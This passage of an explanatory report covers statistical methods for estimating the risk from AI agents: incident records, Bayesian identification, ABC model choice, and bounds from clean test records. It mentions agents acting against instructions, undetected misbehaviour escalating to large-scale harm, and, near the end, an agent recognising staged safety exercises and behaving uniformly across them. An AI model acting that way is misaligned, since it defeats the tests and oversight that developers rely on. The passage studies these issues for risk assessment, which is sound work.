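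Researchers need to collect some of this evidence soon. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become increasingly difficult to observe as more criminals adopt it. Uplift studies may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

### What the incident records contain

Cybersecurity has better records than other areas of AI risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of data on software flaws and breaches, while experts on biological attacks have no comparable database.

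Even the cyber records are difficult to use. One source Murray and colleagues consulted counts 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They calculate that if about 3,000 people were responsible, each made more than 160,000 attempts that year. The source probably counts every fraudulent email or automated scan as an attempt, whereas SaferAI's model counts only attempts to break into a chosen company. An analyst who compared the two counts directly would conclude that the model was wrong by a factor of many thousands.

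Records of AI's role are even less complete. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm it. Incident reports often omit which tools and abilities the AI system used, and sources disagree widely about the cost. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs. Insurers may have these figures in private databases, and analysts can extrapolate from similar incidents without AI. For example, a leaked customer database probably costs a company about as much whether a person or an AI agent leaked it.

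The public evidence on agents that act against their instructions consists mainly of individual cases, such as those in METR's catalogue and the incidents OpenAI has published about its own agents. These cases are valuable for building a simulator, because one well-documented incident can reveal a route to harm that the modellers left out. They are much less useful for estimating rates, since an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises it as misbehaviour and decides to publish it, and the likelihood of each step can change from year to year.

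If a company published 20 cases one year and 40 the next, its agents might be misbehaving twice as often, or it might have improved its monitoring or begun to publish milder cases. An analyst could include these possibilities in a simulator, but she could not tell from the count alone which was true. She would also need to know how many sessions the company had searched, how it searched them and how it chose which cases to publish. When Anthropic widened its search for serious security incidents, as described earlier, the apparent rate fell more than a thousandfold.

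Comparing companies by the number of incidents they publish can make a safer company look more dangerous. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and publishes the 40 it catches, while another has 200 and publishes the 20 it catches. The first has fewer incidents and better monitoring, but its published count is twice as high. A company that expects this comparison has a reason to search less thoroughly or publish less.

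Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report problems in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. They base this on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to send data directly to their regulator. Such a system would encourage reporting, but people would still choose what to report. To estimate rates, companies would also have to audit random samples of their agents' sessions and publish the results even when they found nothing.

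## Can the methods say how probable an event is that has never happened?

Random audits would show how often AI agents misbehave and how often staff miss it, but they would contain no example of the last step in the chain, from unnoticed misbehaviour to large-scale harm. An analyst who gives that step a prior and runs ABC will still get a posterior for it. Usually that posterior will match the prior, or differ from it only because of an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

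### Where an update can come from

As before, h is the probability that an unnoticed incident leads to large-scale harm. Let φ stand for all the unknowns that affect the company's records, such as how often agents misbehave. Suppose the records x would look the same whatever the value of h:

p(x | φ, h) = p(x | φ)

Bayes' rule then gives

p(φ, h | x) = p(x | φ) × p(φ) × p(h | φ) / p(x) = p(φ | x) × p(h | φ).

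The data appear only in p(φ | x). For any particular value of φ, h therefore has the same distribution after the data as before. The posterior for h alone is an average over φ:

p(h | x) = Σ p(h | φ) × p(φ | x), summed over every possible φ.

If the analyst treated h and φ as independent beforehand, p(h | φ) is p(h). This term factors out of the sum, the remaining terms add up to one, and the posterior for h equals its prior. ABC gives the same result because it accepts or rejects each run by comparing records that h doesn't affect, so the accepted values of h are a random sample from the prior.

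Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, notes that this holds for any data set, however large. The estimate of h can move only if the prior links h to φ, as Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. Suppose misbehaviour is either rare or common, h is either low or high, and the records raise the probability that misbehaviour is common from 50% to 90%. Three analysts could draw three conclusions:

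| Assumed link | Chance that h is high if misbehaviour is common | Chance that h is high if misbehaviour is rare | Chance that h is high, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that misbehave often are also more dangerous | 80% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agents that misbehave often are clumsy and easy to stop | 20% | 80% | 50% | 26% |

All three analysts have the same simulator and records, but even with unlimited data their answers would settle at 80%, 50% and 20%. Assuming a link can be justified. Epidemiologists link infections to deaths because they have followed many patients from one to the other. For AI, the link is a judgement, and an analyst who reports 74% should report the judgement too.

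The link can also be hard to spot. Gustafson discusses an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. Nothing in the survey shows how many of the 36 were positive, so prevalence could be anywhere from 6.6% to 11.2%. If results went missing at random, it would be about 6.9%. The survey data cannot test that assumption, yet a standard Bayesian comparison favours a model with it over one without it by 3.73 to 1.

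This apparent evidence comes from the priors, both of which Gustafson had chosen to be neutral. Under the model without the assumption, the most probable share of missing survey results is half, while under the other model every share is equally probable. Only 5% were missing, which is more probable under the second prior. If half had been missing, the same calculation would have favoured the model without the assumption by 1.5 to 1.

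Tests of AI behaviour have the same limitation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that different hypotheses about a model's alignment can predict identical behaviour in every test a developer runs, and that more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

### Six incidents in two years

A company may want to know which of several scenarios is right, rather than estimate a number within one of them. This is harder, because a summary of the data that is ideal for fitting each scenario can be useless for choosing between them.

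Suppose a company has had six serious incidents in two years. The incidents may be independent, so that yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, or they may come in clusters. The geometric distribution is a simple model of clustering, in which the probability of each yearly count is a fixed fraction of the probability of the count one lower. For the same average, it gives more quiet years and more very bad ones than the Poisson distribution.

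If the incidents are independent, each of the six is equally likely to fall in either year. Under the geometric model, all seven possible counts for the first year, from zero to six, are equally probable.

| Incidents in the first and second year | Probability if independent | Probability if clustered | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 31.3% | 14.3% | 2.2 to 1 for independence |
| 2 and 4 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 1.6 to 1 for independence |
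| 1 and 5 | 9.4% | 14.3% | 1.5 to 1 for clustering |
| 0 and 6 | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9 to 1 for clustering |

The total is six in every row. An analyst who gave ABC only the total would get the same answer for an even split as for six incidents in one year. She might think the total is enough because it is a sufficient summary for either model alone, meaning that once the total is known, the yearly counts add no information about the average rate.

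Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011) use this pair of models in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice* to show how far the two comparisons can differ. For summaries that are sufficient within each model,

true Bayes factor = Bayes factor from the summaries × correction,

where the correction is how much more probable the remaining details are under one model than the other. Here it is the odds in the table. With the priors that Robert and colleagues use, the total of six favours independence by only 1.05 to 1, so nearly all the evidence is in the correction, which ABC never sees.

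More years of data don't help if only the total is used. If the company averages three incidents a year, the odds calculated from the total settle at about 1.25 to 1 in favour of clustering, even when the incidents are independent. In that case, the odds calculated from twenty separate yearly counts would typically favour independence by hundreds to one.

The problem also arises in realistic applications. Robert and colleagues simulated genetic data under rival histories of three populations, and compared ABC with a slower method that approximates the likelihood. The two methods hardly ever disagreed about which history was more probable when ABC used 24 summaries, but they disagreed for 12% of the data sets when it used 15, and for 26% with a more complicated pair of histories. These data sets were deliberately small, and when the team simulated many more genetic markers and individuals,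 ABC chose the right history every time.

#### When summaries are good enough

*Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice* (Marin, Pillai and colleagues, 2011) works out when such a comparison is reliable. Under some technical conditions, ABC will eventually choose the right model if that model can reproduce the expected values of the summaries and its rival cannot do so with any parameter values. If both models can, the odds either remain inconclusive or drift towards the model with fewer effective parameters, regardless of which model is true.

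Their example compares the bell curve with the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have a variance of 1 and an unknown centre. The mean, median and variance cannot distinguish them, because either model can match all three. The median distance from the centre does distinguish them, because it is 0.67 for the bell curve and 0.49 for the Laplace distribution.

For the incidents, the analyst could use the mean and variance of the yearly counts. If the mean is 3, the variance should be about 3 under independence and 12 under the geometric model, and neither model can match both the mean and the variance of the other. She can find such differences by simulating both models before she has real data. But with only two years of records, her estimate of the variance would be very rough.

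#### What neural networks change

The best summaries would be the exact probabilities of the rival models, but *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) points out that nobody can compute these in the cases that call for ABC. Neural networks can learn to approximate them. In *Evidence Networks*, Jeffrey (2023) trains a network on simulations from both models to output a function of the Bayes factor directly. Chatha and colleagues' method, neural evidence estimation, instead trains a normalising flow on one model's simulations to estimate how probable the real data are under that model. A network that receives the yearly counts, not just their total, can learn that the split between years matters.

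The networks are less dependable when the candidate models are wrong. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared four neural approaches in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*. On a simple problem, all four were fairly accurate when one of the two candidates had produced the data. When neither had, the two approaches that estimate the evidence or model probabilities directly became inaccurate. The two that first estimate a posterior for the parameters did much better, though one needs a formula for the likelihood. Jeffrey, however, found a direct network more accurate than estimating the probability of the data under each model, so the ranking seems to depend on the test.

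This weakness is a problem because people who compare models expect at least some of them to be wrong. Even a perfect network could not distinguish between two scenarios that predict the same records and differ only in h. Their exact Bayes factor is 1, unless their priors for the other parameters differ, as in the HIV survey.

### What a clean record shows

A developer tests a model on a million conversations and finds no catastrophic failures. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in a million. In general, the bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

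*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures in use as the number of queries times the probability of failure. At a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in a million means 3,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, because the test shows only that a much higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure.

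The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader recognises every failure. If the million conversations are minor variations on 10,000 different ones, the bound could be as high as 300 in a million. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

Published results of zero often leave these questions open. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. One from OpenAI covers repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counts tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times each. Neither number can be used directly in the formula as a count of independent trials. A figure of 0% with no denominator may be rounded, so it doesn't establish that there were no failures.

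#### How much a clean record should change anyone's mind

A clean record can be strong evidence about common failures and almost worthless for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts and asks how far a clean result favours a low failure rate over one twice as high:

| Rates compared | Odds in favour of the lower rate |
|---|---|
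| 1 in 200 against 1 in 100 | 14 to 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 against 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 in 20,000 against 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 |

Kaur concludes that a larger test of the same kind is the wrong way to assess the rarest failures. If the higher rate were below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts could not double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Extrapolating from near misses, as described earlier, can assess rarer failures, but only ones that the tester knows how to measure.

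#### Failures nobody has thought of

The developer may also worry about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial shows a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure appeared once each in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 0.12%.

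*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper bound that a developer can check after every session. Its guarantee holds even if testers keep looking and stop when they like the answer, unlike that of an ordinary 95% bound. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than simpler bounds based on Good-Turing. The basic method assumes that test sessions are independent draws from real use, but Li and colleagues extend it to cases where test sessions differ from real use in known ways and where graders are imperfect.

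The bound limits how often new kinds of failure appear, but not how much harm they do. If a model handles a billion sessions a day, a developer who stops testing once the bound reaches 1 in 10,000 could still see new kinds of failure in 100,000 of them. Most would probably be trivial, but the method cannot show whether any would be catastrophic.

#### The absence of a catastrophe

The absence of a catastrophe is also an observation, and unlike incident reports, it depends on h. If a company's agents have had U unnoticed incidents and none led to large-scale harm, the probability of that record is (1 − h)^U. The 95% upper bound on h is 3.3% with 90 unnoticed incidents and 26% with ten. In the example at the start, the ten known incidents fitted both values of U equally well, so the company would need an audit to know which bound applies.

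Time without a catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If agents had been in wide use for three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate would still be about one a year. That bound would apply only to the agents used in those years. A more capable agent could have a higher h, and using the older record to bound it would require another assumption about how the two are related.

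### What an analyst can honestly report

One option is to report only what the data can establish. For the HIV survey, this means reporting that 6.6% to 11.2% of the people tested were infected, without guessing why results went missing. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) applies this idea to a class of economic models. Its method puts a prior only on quantities the data can determine, then computes a posterior for the whole range of answers compatible with them. If that range is probably empty, something is wrong with the model.

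These bounds don't depend on a guess about h, so people who disagree about AI risk can accept the same ones. But they can be too wide to be useful. The HIV range is narrow because fewer than 5% of the results were missing. For a catastrophe that needs a more capable system than any built so far, every result is missing, so the range for h runs from zero to one.

An analyst who wants a narrower answer has to use a prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves that enough data will determine which region the answer lies in, but the prior determines the probabilities inside that region. The analyst can show how much the choice of prior matters by repeating the calculation with several priors.

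For the same million clean conversations, under a prior in which all failure rates from zero to one are equally probable, the expected rate is 1 in a million, or 1,000 failures a day at a billion conversations a day. Under another reasonable prior, in which every power of ten between 1 in 100 and 1 in a trillion is equally probable, the expected number is about 76 failures a day. Reporting both figures shows readers that the choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of 13.

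The objection is that someone has to choose which priors to include. A long list can produce a range too wide to be useful. If the list is short, the priors may agree only because they reflect the same prejudice. Asking more experts, as in the risk models described earlier, doesn't solve this if they all rely on the same arguments.

Gustafson tests giving an untestable assumption some probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. In the HIV example, this lowered the typical error by 16% when the assumption held in half of the cases, and raised it by 12% when the assumption never held. The approach is worth using for someone with good reasons to believe the assumption, but assumptions about h seldom have that much support.

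### Shortening the list of scenarios

Evidence can rule out some scenarios even when nobody can say how probable the remaining ones are. If an audit shows that at least 90 unnoticed incidents have passed without large-scale harm, a scenario in which one in ten leads to such harm is almost certainly wrong for those agents, because the chance of that record under the scenario is less than 1 in 10,000. History matching applies the same reasoning to many outputs at once and needs no prior for h.

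History matching can rule out only scenarios that predict something people could have seen by now. A scenario in which agents behave well until they become much more capable makes no such prediction, so current records can't rule it out. The allowance for the simulator's own errors would also be a guess, because an AI scenario has no record of past matches like the one O'Gara and colleagues relied on.

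It may be more productive to look for an observation to which the remaining scenarios assign different probabilities. The company with six incidents could look up their dates. Where no such record exists, somebody has to design a test, and Kaur's analysis shows why a test's design can matter more than its size. Suppose a test provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If a model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, passing the test once makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is safe. A benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. If a test provokes harmful behaviour from 90% of both safe and unsafe models, passing it provides no evidence that a model is safe.

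A similar test could give some information about h. A company could stage a harmless incident in which an agent goes unnoticed at first, and see whether staff contain it before it reaches a critical system. If staff would succeed 90% of the time under one scenario and 40% under another, a single failure would favour the second scenario by 6 to 1, and a single success would favour the first by 2.25 to 1.

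These odds are only as accurate as the predictions used to calculate them. Kaur's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured such rates for a real test of catastrophic behaviour. The exercise would also miss any route to harm that its designers had not imagined. If the agent recognises the exercises and adopts one strategy for all of them, repeating them adds little information, because each result reflects only that strategy.

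### Choosing without a probability

A company has to decide whether to release an agent even if several scenarios survive. It can look for a policy that does tolerably in all of them. Suppose large-scale harm would cost $10 billion, and full release would lead to 50 unnoticed incidents a year. A limited release, with fewer permissions and more audits, would cut these to five but cost $200 million in lost business. Not releasing the agent would cost $2 billion. The expected yearly costs are:

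| Value of h | Full release | Limited release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $250 million | $2 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |

Limited release is at most about $200 million worse than the best choice. Full release could be nearly $9 billion worse, and no release nearly $2 billion worse. Decision theorists call this shortfall regret, and minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. People who disagree about h by a factor of 2,000 can still agree on a policy by using this rule.

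Uuk and colleagues take a similar position on loss of control. They recommend sustained investment in evaluation, rather than dismissal or short-term alarm, because the harm could be irreversible and the evidence can be improved.

The rule's weakness is that it ignores how probable each scenario is, so one extreme scenario can determine which option it selects. If the company adds a scenario in which h is 1 in 2, limited release has an expected cost of about $25 billion, and not releasing the agent becomes the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Judging whether that scenario belongs in the table can be as contentious as choosing a prior.

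Data can sometimes justify removing a scenario. If h were 1 in 2, ten unnoticed incidents would all pass without harm only about once in 1,000 times, so an audit that found ten harmless incidents would be a good reason to remove the scenario. This would hold only for agents like the ones audited, so the company will have to consider the scenario again when it builds a much more capable agent.
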